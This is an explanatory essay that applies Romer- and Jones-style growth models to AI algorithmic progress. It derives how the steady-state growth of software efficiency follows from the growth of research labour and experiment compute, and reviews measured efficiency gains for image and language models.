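# Steady-state rates of AI algorithmic progress when researchers and experiment compute both grow

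## What do software efficiency and a steady rate of progress mean?

Training an AI system takes a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This number, known as training compute, accounts for much of the cost of building a system. The training compute needed for any given result has been falling for years because researchers find better network designs and training recipes. A developer can therefore match an older system with a fraction of the computation it originally took. This is usually called algorithmic progress.

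Over the same years, AI companies have hired many more researchers and given them many more computers to experiment on. Part of the progress presumably comes from that growing effort, which raises the question of how much of it would continue if the effort stopped growing. Growth economists have argued about the same question for whole economies since around 1990. Their debate produced a small model that relates the growth rate of a technology to the growth rates of the research inputs behind it, and AI researchers have since borrowed it. If the inputs grow at constant rates, the model predicts that the technology will eventually grow at a constant rate too, and it gives a formula for that rate.

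### Software efficiency and effective compute

Software efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that reaching a certain test score takes 900 units of training compute one year, 300 the next, and 100 the year after that. A triples each year because the compute required falls to a third, even though the saving shrinks from 600 units to 200.

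Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Their fixed level is GPT-2's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. By their figure, algorithmic progress cut the requirement for reaching that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

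Measuring efficiency at a "fixed level of performance" requires choosing a measure of performance and a scale of training. Loss is convenient to measure, but few people care about it for its own sake, and Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller accounting would also include what models can do on practical tasks. Scale matters because the same invention can improve efficiency far more in a large training run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of progress improved efficiency perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 operations. At the scale of 2023 training runs, about a million times larger, it attributes a 352-fold gain to a single change, the switch from LSTMs (an older network design for text) to the transformer (the design behind today's language models). So A differs with the size of the training run, but the models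 discussed below use one number for all sizes. This simplification matters when people compare measurements taken at different scales.

A leaves out one very large source of better AI systems, which is that developers also spend more compute on each training run. To count both, researchers multiply them:

effective compute = A × training compute

The developer in the example used 900 units of compute in the first year. In the second year A has tripled, and the developer also buys four times as much compute, 3,600 units. Getting the same result with first-year algorithms would have taken 10,800 units, so effective compute has risen twelvefold, threefold from algorithms and fourfold from the extra chips. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times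 between 2012 and 2018. It attributed a factor of 300,000 to growth in compute and a factor of 25 to algorithms, and described the latter as a conservative estimate.

From here on, we discuss only A. Training a bigger model with last year's methods raises effective compute but doesn't change A.

### Growth rates, factors and doubling times

Economists measure the growth rate of a quantity, written g, as the yearly change in its natural logarithm. For a quantity that triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. Logarithms are useful here because they turn multiplication into addition. In the example above, effective compute grew at 1.10 from algorithms plus 1.39 from extra chips, or about 2.5 in total. The doubling time in years is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by g.

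| Growth rate (g, per year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02× | 35 years |
| 0.35 | 1.4× | 24 months |
| 0.41 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| 0.69 | 2× | 12 months |
| 0.92 | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| 1.10 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| 1.39 | 4× | 6 months |
| 2.30 | 10× | 3.6 months |

At the slow growth rates of a national economy, g and the everyday percentage are practically the same number, but at the growth rates seen in AI they differ substantially. A quantity that triples in a year has grown by 200 percent in everyday terms, while its g is 1.10. A reader who takes that g to mean everyday growth of "110 percent a year" would think the quantity had only slightly more than doubled.

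The table is useful because the literature uses all three forms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses doubling times, so if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed result, effective compute doubles every 12 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the compute requirement halves roughly every eight months, which is a g of about 1.04. The GPT-2 example is a total of 700-fold over seven years. Spread evenly, that is a g of 0.94, or about 2.5 times a year.

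A "steady rate" means a constant g, so A follows a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis and curves upwards on an ordinary one. Economists use the term "steady state", or "balanced growth", for the path on which A grows at a constant rate because its inputs do, even though the level of technology itself keeps rising.

### What goes into research

Two inputs produce improvements in A. Research labour, L, is the number of people working on better AI algorithms, ideally adjusted for their skill. Experiment compute, E, is the computation they use to test algorithms.

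It takes both because of how the work goes. A researcher suspects that a change to, say, the way a network handles long texts would make training cheaper. Theory rarely settles the matter. So the team trains one model with the change and one without it, compares the two, and then perhaps repeats the comparison with larger models to see whether the gain holds up. If a company hired ten times as many researchers and bought no computers, most of them would be waiting for a machine. If it bought ten times as many computers and hired nobody, the machines would mostly run minor variations on the few ideas that the existing staff had time to think of. (How well one input can stand in for the other is a matter of dispute, and a good deal turns on it.)

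Cunningham and colleagues cite You (2025) for an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. "Experiments" here means any training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product.

This means compute contributes to progress in two ways. Compute used in a final training run raises effective compute directly but doesn't change A. Compute used in an experiment raises A if the experiment leads to a useful discovery, and a higher A reduces the compute that every later training run needs to reach a given performance. A shortage of chips would therefore slow AI progress twice, first through smaller training runs and later through slower algorithmic progress.

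### Constant effort, constant growth?

The model's ancestor is a theory of whole economies. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, started from a peculiarity of ideas: once somebody has created a design, any number of people can use it at the same time, which is not true of a machine or a skilled worker. Algorithms fit this description well. A better training method costs its inventors a lot of work once, and after that it can improve every training run in the company. (Romer also assumed that every researcher has free access to all existing knowledge. AI companies that keep their methods secret strain that assumption.)

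Romer then needed a rule for how fast new designs appear. He chose

dA/dt = δ × H × A

Here A is the stock of designs, H is the amount of skilled labour in research, and δ is a constant. A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on earlier work. Romer argued that an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on a hundred years of solved design problems. Dividing both sides by A gives a technology growth rate of δ × H. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces the same percentage growth every year, indefinitely, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

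All of this depends on researchers' productivity rising exactly in proportion to A. If it rises more slowly, growth with a fixed research staff gradually slows. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". His kind of theory could not settle the empirical question of whether research opportunities were running out, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

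### Research effort rose and growth did not

Five years later, Jones (1995) presented evidence against Romer's rule in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Under Romer's rule, growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers, so the fivefold American increase should have raised growth from around 2 percent a year to something like 10 percent.

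Contrary to Romer's rule, productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Jones also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987, where it missed actual income by only about 5 percent. His statistics are not precise enough to rule out a modest speed-up. The margin of error on the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is up to nearly two percentage points, but Romer's rule implies an increase of about eight.

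Jones argued that pooling countries, to allow for ideas crossing borders, would not change the result, because the number of researchers was rising in all four countries he looked at. He also considered it too ad hoc to suppose that some other force had been slowing growth throughout, since that force would have had to strengthen exponentially, at just the rate needed to cancel the exponential rise in research.

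*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) fixes Romer's model by dropping the exact proportionality. Past discoveries may still help researchers, but not by enough to keep percentage growth constant with a constant number of researchers. Long-run growth then depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, rather than on how many there are, as in Romer's model. A subsidy that permanently doubles the number of researchers speeds up growth for a while. Growth then returns to its old rate, but technology stays at a higher level than it would have reached without the subsidy.

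Romer's rule could still hold if the extra researchers had all gone into new products, so that the number working on any one product never rose. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by looking at single technologies. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, 35 percent a year, held for decades, but keeping it up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Since the number of researchers rose 18-fold and growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If Romer's rule had held for chips, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by the end of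 the period.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) reviews the other cases, which include crop yields and deaths from cancer and heart disease. In nearly all of them, proportional improvements became harder to find. Researchers may find as many new techniques each year as before, but to keep the rate of progress steady, each one has to add the same percentage to a technology that is already much better.

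How much harder progress becomes varies widely. Chips are the mildest case in the collection, with density doubling roughly twenty times while research effort doubled a little over four times. Corn and soybeans come out about thirty times worse on the measure Jones uses. I doubt anyone could tell from this list where AI algorithms belong, and the chip figure in particular is not a safe proxy for them.

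### Why steady progress then needs growing effort

Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 100 researcher-years and each further doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so the next three take 200, 400 and 800. A team that stays at 100 people finishes the first doubling in one year, the second in two, the third in four and the fourth in eight. A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls from 100 percent in the first year to about 6 percent a year after fifteen years.

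If the team doubles in size every year, it has 100 people for the first doubling of efficiency, 200 for the second and 400 for the third, and each doubling takes one year. To hold this pace, the team's effort has to grow by the same ratio in every period, which is exponential growth. The same argument holds for a smaller ratio. For chips, each doubling of density took roughly 15 percent more research effort than the last, so a research workforce that grew by about 7 percent a year could keep Moore's law going.

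Better training can contribute to such growth in effort, but Jones doubts that it can sustain it for long. Twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive by some fixed amount, and the next generation gains the same amount from the same schooling. Continued growth therefore requires more researchers, but in the very long run their number cannot grow faster than the economy's population. AI research is a small field that can still draw people from others, so its headcount can outpace population for some time. Its other input, experiment compute, depends on chip production and on what companies are willing to spend.

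## How does the steady rate follow from growth in researchers and compute?

The steady rate of progress that a given growth in effort can sustain depends on how well extra effort turns into discoveries and how quickly further discoveries become harder to make. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) combines both factors in one equation, applied here to software efficiency.

### The law of motion

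dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Economists call this a law of motion because it describes how fast A is changing at any moment. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the yearly gain in software efficiency. R is research effort, a single index that combines researchers and experiment compute. The constant θ (theta) scales the yearly gain, and its value depends on the units used for A and R. The two exponents determine how strongly the yearly gain depends on A and R.

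The effort exponent, λ (lambda), determines how much the pace of discovery rises when more people and machines work at the same time. Doubling research effort multiplies that pace by 2^λ, so the gain per year doubles if λ is 1, rises by 41 percent if λ is 0.5, and rises by only 19 percent if λ is 0.25. Economists often expect λ to be below 1 because teams that work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, an effect they call "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

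Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that with a constant λ, the law still implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, even though real experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to wait for others. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the existing level of A limits how much a sudden burst of effort can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

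Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given effort can produce by 2^β, where β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. When β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. A fixed team then adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so its percentage gain shrinks, as in the earlier example of the team of 100 people who needed twice as long for each successive doubling. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers, and the yearly gain in A rises as A rises. But it rises more slowly than A, so the percentage gain still shrinks. When β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

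Applying the law also requires a sensible measure of A. Erdil and colleagues suggest one that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. An engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rises by a roughly constant amount each time its computing time doubles. Erdil and colleagues therefore convert rating gains into savings of computing time, counting about 100 Elo points as one doubling of A.

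Research effort itself combines two inputs:

R = L^(1−s) · E^s

L is research labour, E is experiment compute, and s is the compute share. A 1 percent rise in compute raises research effort by s percent, and a 1 percent rise in labour raises it by 1−s percent. If s is 0.67, ten times as much compute with the same staff raises research effort 4.7-fold, while ten times the staff with the same compute raises it 2.1-fold. Ten times as much of both raises it tenfold, because the exponents s and 1−s add up to 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this last property is harmless, since λ absorbs any advantage or disadvantage of scale.

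Economists call this way of combining inputs the Cobb-Douglas form. Its strongest assumption is that an extra 1 percent of compute always adds the same percentage to research effort, no matter how few researchers there are to use it. Other forms don't make this assumption.

A company's spending is some evidence of the size of s. Suppose a company spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on staff. Raising compute by 1 percent then costs twice as much as raising staff by 1 percent. If the company has balanced its spending well, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same research effort. The 1 percent of compute must therefore add twice as much research effort as the 1 percent of staff, so the exponents are 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, the same as the spending shares. Cunningham and colleagues caution that if the company has misjudged the balance, its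 spending reflects only what its managers believe about the value of each input.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set s to 1 in their main model, which leaves compute as the only research input. This simplifies their mathematics, and they consider it plausible that compute, rather than labour, is the main limit on research. They add labour back in an appendix.

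### From the law to a steady rate

Dividing both sides of the law by A gives the growth rate, since g_A is dA/dt as a fraction of A:

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

As long as β is positive, growing effort raises this growth rate and growing efficiency lowers it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln R

The next step is to differentiate with respect to time. The constant ln θ disappears, and the rate of change of the logarithm of a quantity is just its growth rate, so

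(1/g_A) · dg_A/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

The left-hand side is the proportional change in the growth rate itself. In a steady state the growth rate is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and λ · g_R equals β · g_A. The same treatment of the formula for R gives g_R = (1−s) · g_L + s · g_E, an average of the two input growth rates weighted by their exponents. Putting the two together gives the steady rate:

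g_A = (λ/β) · [(1−s) · g_L + s · g_E]

The same equation shows why growth should settle at this rate. If A grows faster than this, β · g_A exceeds λ · g_R and A's growth rate falls. If A grows more slowly, its growth rate rises.

The result depends on the two exponents only through their ratio, r = λ/β, which is the return to research. In the steady state, A doubles r times for each doubling of research effort, so if r is 1, efficiency and effort grow at the same rate. For computer chips, where progress has become harder only slowly, r is nearly 5.

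Very different values of λ and β can therefore produce the same steady rate. With λ = 1 and β = 1.05, effort converts into discoveries without loss, but each doubling of A more than halves the growth rate from a given effort. With λ = 0.25 and β = 0.26, parallel work is highly wasteful, but each doubling of A lowers the growth rate from a given effort by only about a sixth. Both pairs give an r of roughly 0.95. If A and R have both grown exponentially throughout, we can estimate only the ratio λ/β from their history, not λ and β separately.

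Cunningham and colleagues derive the steady-state relation without assuming that the exponents stay constant. In their version, λ and β are the strengths of the two effects at a given time, and g_A divided by g_R equals the return to research as long as g_A is roughly constant. The relation is therefore somewhat more general than the law above.

### A worked example

Ho and Whitfill supply a set of figures based mainly on OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022. Research labour grows at 0.85 a year (2.3 times), experiment compute grows at 1.3 a year (3.7 times), and s is 0.67. Research effort then grows at

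g_R = 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 0.28 + 0.87 = 1.15

With r = 0.955, software efficiency grows at 0.955 × 1.15, or about 1.10 a year, which is a tripling.

| Input | Growth rate | Exponent in R | Contribution to g_R | Contribution to g_A | Yearly factor in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.3× |
| Experiment compute | 1.30 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 2.3× |
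| Both | – | – | 1.15 | 1.10 | 3.0× |

In this example, compute accounts for about 76 percent of algorithmic progress and labour for 24 percent. Compute contributes more because it grows faster and its exponent is twice as large. If hiring stopped and compute kept growing at the same pace, the steady rate would fall from 1.10 to 0.83, and A would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year. If experiment compute stopped growing and hiring continued, A would grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year. It would then double about every two and a half years, compared with every seven and a half months when both inputs grow.

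The close match with measured progress is not evidence for the law. Ho and Whitfill started from an estimate that A was growing at about 1.1 a year, assumed a steady state, and divided by 1.15 to get r, so multiplying r by 1.15 just returns the original estimate. The example is a prediction only if r comes from another source or is applied to a period with different input growth.

The division between labour and compute is also less certain than the total. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of s run from about 0.59 to 0.75. Over that range, g_R rises only from 1.12 to 1.19, because the two inputs grow at fairly similar rates, but compute's share of the progress rises from 69 to 82 percent. Whitfill and colleagues cite the same post for a labour exponent of about 0.67, although the post gives 0.67 as the exponent on compute. Swapping the exponents would reduce compute's share of the growth in research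 effort to 43 percent, which matters to anyone using the model to estimate the effect of a chip shortage.

### Levels and growth rates

θ and the size of the inputs appear in the law but not in the formula for the steady rate. For example, the formula includes how fast the workforce grows, but not how many people it has.

Suppose a company doubles its research staff overnight and the staff then keeps growing at 0.85 a year. With the exponents from the example, research effort jumps by 26 percent. If λ is 1, growth in A immediately rises from 1.10 to 1.38 a year. But faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so growth gradually falls back to 1.10. A ends up about 24 percent higher than it would have been without the extra staff. At a growth rate of 1.10, this is a permanent lead of about two and a half months. Doubling experiment compute once instead gives a permanent lead of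 nearly five months.

If r stays the same, a lower λ makes the boost to growth smaller and longer-lasting but doesn't change the final gain. With λ at 0.25, doubling the staff raises growth only from 1.10 to 1.16, and A again ends up 24 percent higher.

Economists call such a permanent gain a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which changes the growth rate for good. The distinction also applies to two companies that keep all their discoveries to themselves, one with ten times the researchers and ten times the experiment compute of the other. If their inputs grow at the same rates, they have the same steady rate of progress. The larger company's algorithms are about nine times as efficient, which puts it two years ahead, and that lead stays constant.

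A company or government can change the long-run rate only by lastingly changing how fast the research workforce or the supply of experiment compute grows.

It can be hard to tell a growth effect from a series of level effects. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, describes this puzzle in American data. The country had been raising its research intensity and the time people spent acquiring skills. In standard theory, such changes raise growth temporarily and the level of income permanently, but American income per person behaved as if the economy were already on its balanced growth path. A long series of increases can look like this because each new boost arrives before the last one has worn off. The expansion of AI research staff is also a series of such increases.

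θ drops out of the steady rate only because labour and compute grow for reasons outside the law. A note in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives θ a larger role. The post, from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, considers AI systems that do all the research, so that research effort itself rises with A. In the special case where this loop produces exponential growth, θ helps set the growth rate. Even there, it is r rather than θ that determines whether growth fades, stays constant or explodes.

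### When ideas do not get harder to find

The formula divides by β, so it is undefined when β is zero. In that case the growth rate is θ · R^λ, which keeps rising as long as research effort grows. Romer's model is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1. If β and λ are both zero, A grows at the rate θ regardless of research effort, which is how older growth models treated technology.

With β = 0, the example's input growth makes A's growth rate climb rapidly instead of holding steady. If A starts out growing at 1.10 a year, research effort grows at 1.15 a year, and λ is 1, then A rises about eightfold in the first year and almost 700-fold in the second. So if research effort has been growing this fast while A has only tripled each year, either β is well above zero or λ is close to zero.

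A negative β means that every discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier, so growth accelerates even if research effort stays constant. With β at −0.5 and a starting growth rate of 1.10, the first doubling of A takes 6.4 months, the second 4.5 months and the third 3.2 months. The doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and in the equation A reaches infinity after about 22 months. No real technology can do that, so the law must break down before then, but the early acceleration might still be real.

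Cunningham and colleagues sort these cases by how much a 1 percent rise in A changes the yearly gain dA/dt, with research effort held constant. In the notation used here, the effect is 1−β percent. Growth fades if the effect is below 1 percent, is constant if it is exactly 1 percent, and accelerates in a self-sustaining way if it is above 1 percent. They add that these effects may change as technology advances, so an acceleration can end when another part of the research holds it back.

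Nearly all of Bloom and colleagues' case studies, which range from crops to computer chips, suggest that β is positive. For software, the clearest case is Stockfish, where Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07, about seven standard errors above zero. Their estimates for computer vision and three other kinds of software are also positive, with medians between 0.65 and 1.29, but these are not evidence that β is positive. Erdil and colleagues had too little data in those fields to estimate β freely, and the range of values they started from included only positive numbers.

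### How long the approach takes

A constant growth rate is where the model ends up, and it can take a while to get there. While growth is still adjusting, the ratio of g_A to g_R differs from r, so an estimate that assumes a steady state will be wrong. How wrong depends on the speed of the adjustment, which follows from the equation for the change in the growth rate. With g written for g_A, it reads

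dg/dt = g · (λ · g_R − β · g)

If research effort grows at a constant rate, this equation has an exact solution:

g(t) = g* / [1 + (g*/g₀ − 1) · e^(−λ·g_R·t)]

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g* is the steady rate r · g_R. As time passes, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and g approaches g*.

The result is simpler in doubling times. The gap between the current doubling time of A and its steady value halves every

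ln 2 / (λ · g_R)

years. This holds exactly, whatever the size of the gap. For growth rates it holds approximately when g is already close to g*, which is why people describe it as the half-life of small deviations.

Erdil and colleagues' solution for A helps explain the half-life. When β is positive, A^β equals its starting value plus a constant multiple of all the R^λ accumulated since the start. If effort grows exponentially, recent effort makes up most of this sum, and the starting value soon hardly matters. The half-life is the time R^λ takes to double, so faster input growth or a higher λ shortens it.

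With inputs growing at 1.15 a year, as in the example, the half-life is about 7 months if λ is 1 and about 29 months if λ is 0.25. In the table, A starts out growing at 0.55 a year, half its steady rate, and r is 0.955 throughout.

| Years since start | g_A with λ = 1 | g_A with λ = 0.5 | g_A with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
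| 4 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Half-life | 7 months | 14 months | 29 months |

Growth reaches 1.00 after two years in the fastest case and after eight years in the slowest. If λ is 0.25, someone who measured both growth rates two years after the start would divide 0.70 by 1.15 and conclude that r was 0.61 rather than 0.955.

Whitfill and colleagues use the steady-state formula without any adjustment period. They argue that ignoring the transition introduces little error because compute is growing so quickly that the half-life is "on the order of months". They are right if λ is 1, because only compute matters in their main model, and with compute growing at 1.3 a year the half-life would be between six and seven months.

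But the claim depends on λ as much as on fast compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues quote a value of about 0.95 for the ratio λ/β but none for λ alone, and that ratio is compatible with any λ because β can change to match. At λ = 0.25 and compute growth of 1.3, their half-life would be about 26 months, so ignoring the transition would distort a forecast for several years.

There is little direct evidence on λ. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimate a median of 1.41, with a 90 percent range from 0.29 to 6.0. At the example's input growth, the median implies a half-life of 5 months and the low end implies 25 months. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress. Better-measured data from the chess program Stockfish give a λ of 0.39, which would imply a half-life of about 18 months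 at AI's input growth. Together with the meta-analysis that found strong diminishing returns, this makes a half-life of one to two years easier to defend than one of a few months. However, chess programmers may duplicate each other's work more or less than AI researchers do.

The half-life also lengthens when the inputs grow more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the half-life to become only "slightly longer" in the slowdowns they consider. By the formula, halving the growth rate of research effort doubles the half-life, from 7 months to 14 if λ is 1, and from 29 months to almost five years if λ is 0.25. They also mention delays that the equation leaves out, such as the time needed to train a model before deploying it.

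When growth is far from its steady state, the ratio of growth rates can be a poor estimate of r, as it is for the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. Between 2013 and 2024, tests per day grew at 23 percent a year and the engine's efficiency at 55 percent. Dividing efficiency growth by test growth gives an r of about 2.4, while fitting the law to the full history gives 0.83, roughly a third as much.

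The half-life accounts for much of the discrepancy. With a λ of 0.39 and effort growing at 0.23 a year, the half-life is 7.7 years, and the record is only about eleven years long. At the fitted r, the steady rate would have been about 0.19 a year, far below Stockfish's actual growth. Part of that growth came in a single jump in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted figures also have a weakness, which Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. People may run more tests when a project looks promising, so the number of tests may be partly a result of progress rather than a cause.

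## How fast has software efficiency risen in vision and language models?

Comparing the steady-state formula with history requires a measurement of g_A, the growth rate of software efficiency. Researchers can train an old network and a newer one to the same score and count the arithmetic operations each needs, or they can collect published results and estimate how much of the improvement did not come from extra compute. Retraining gives more reliable numbers but is practical only for small systems, so most figures for language models come from published results and have very wide margins of error.

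### Matching AlexNet with less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, calculates how much computation later image classifiers needed in training to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks from open-source code, noted when each one reached that accuracy, and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images the network had processed by then.

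By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Small choices about training affect this number. The newer networks had been tuned for the best final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how much each training step adjusts the network, the measured efficiency of the newer networks often rose by another factor of two to four. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62, and using 62 as the baseline would lower the gain to 30-fold.

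Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 17 months at the level of ResNet-50, a more accurate network. Efficiency rose much faster in machine translation, where the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a doubling every six months. Hernandez and Brown picked tasks that had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress, so these rates may not hold for AI in general.

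### Efficiency as a residual

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gathered published results for more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers and fitted an equation that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year. If a 2018 network scores higher than a 2014 network with the same compute and number of images, they attribute the difference to better algorithms.

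In the part of the equation that deals with compute, the predicted score depends on

0.154 × ln(training compute) + 0.159 × (years since 2012)

Waiting one year adds 0.159. Adding the same amount through compute requires raising its natural logarithm by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, so a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in compute. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamplings of their data, the average doubling time was nine months, or a 2.5-fold increase per year, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months.

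Economists measure a country's productivity in much the same way, by subtracting the growth that extra labour and machinery can explain and calling the remainder the Solow residual. Cunningham and colleagues draw this comparison for AI. In their version, A is a capability index divided by training compute, if the index would have risen in proportion to compute without better algorithms.

Any improvement in results that the compute figures don't explain is therefore counted in A, including the effect of better data, and so are errors in the figures themselves. If analysts record only half the compute a new model used, its algorithms will look twice as efficient as they are, and a threefold efficiency gain over a year will look sixfold.

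Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimated halving time of nine months is shorter than the earlier estimate of 16. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and progress looks slower on easy targets because even an old design can reach them with a moderate amount of extra compute. But they estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy on the model's first guess, 6.7 months for 80 percent and under one month for 88 percent. AlexNet scored about 63 percent on this measure, so the halving time at its level should still be under eight months. The choice of target matters a lot near the limit of what current networks can do, but it cannot explain most of the gap between the two estimates.

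Their second reason is that an old network retrained with modern code performs better than it originally did. Hernandez and Brown agree that their copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial settings than the original. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention faster software libraries for graphics chips. These should matter less, since both studies mainly count operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

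The newer networks were not tuned, which could explain much of the gap. If tuning had made the best of them four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level, the doubling time would have been about 11 months. Even without that adjustment, 16 months is well inside the 4-to-25-month interval, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the statistical method to about 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It compares them by their loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that researchers have used as tests for many years. The fitted equation has this form:

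loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the effective size of the network and D is the effective amount of training text. Each is the actual quantity multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows at a constant rate. The constants a, b, p and q come from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to network size times the amount of text, so the growth rates of the two efficiency factors add up to g_A. For example, if each factor doubled every 16 months, the compute required would halve every eight months.

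The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, software efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, so it grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, which later work usually rounds to three. The original 95 percent interval for the doubling time was about 5 to 14 months, or growth by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

That interval was too narrow. Anson Ho, one of the researchers, revisited the estimate with updated data in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, and got an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year with the same central estimate.

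Ho also takes seriously an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill that the equation treats all developers in a given year as equally good at algorithms, though some are clearly better. If the better ones also run the largest training runs, part of their skill is counted as an effect of compute, and the estimate of g_A is too low. If they use less compute, the estimate is too high. Whitfill reckons the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate, or about 12 percent a year.

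Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5 times a year, which agrees well with the central estimate. But they give no margin of error, and a fall in time equals a fall in compute only if the hardware stays the same and runs equally efficiently throughout. If faster chips or better use of them contributed to the 700-fold fall, algorithms improved by less.

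Both figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They leave out post-training, which turns that model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length before it answers. Post-training has produced some of the most visible recent advances, so the figures probably understate recent progress.

### Adding post-training and better data

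Later estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and four co-authors, December 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single capability scale. Ho's Epoch AI essay summarises the paper's three estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency. The main method gives about 6-fold a year, with intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. A simpler regression gives 20-fold. The third method directly compares models of similar ability and gives a central estimate of 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

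Direct comparison of this kind can go badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had simply chosen to use different amounts of compute, but treating the gap as algorithmic progress would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. Aaron Scher made many such comparisons in 2025 and found a median gain of 16-fold a year. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

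These studies still measure mostly pretraining, because companies publish very little about their post-training compute. The scores in the studies include some of the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures may leave out some of the compute it used. In that case, the residual attributed to better algorithms includes gains that came from extra compute.

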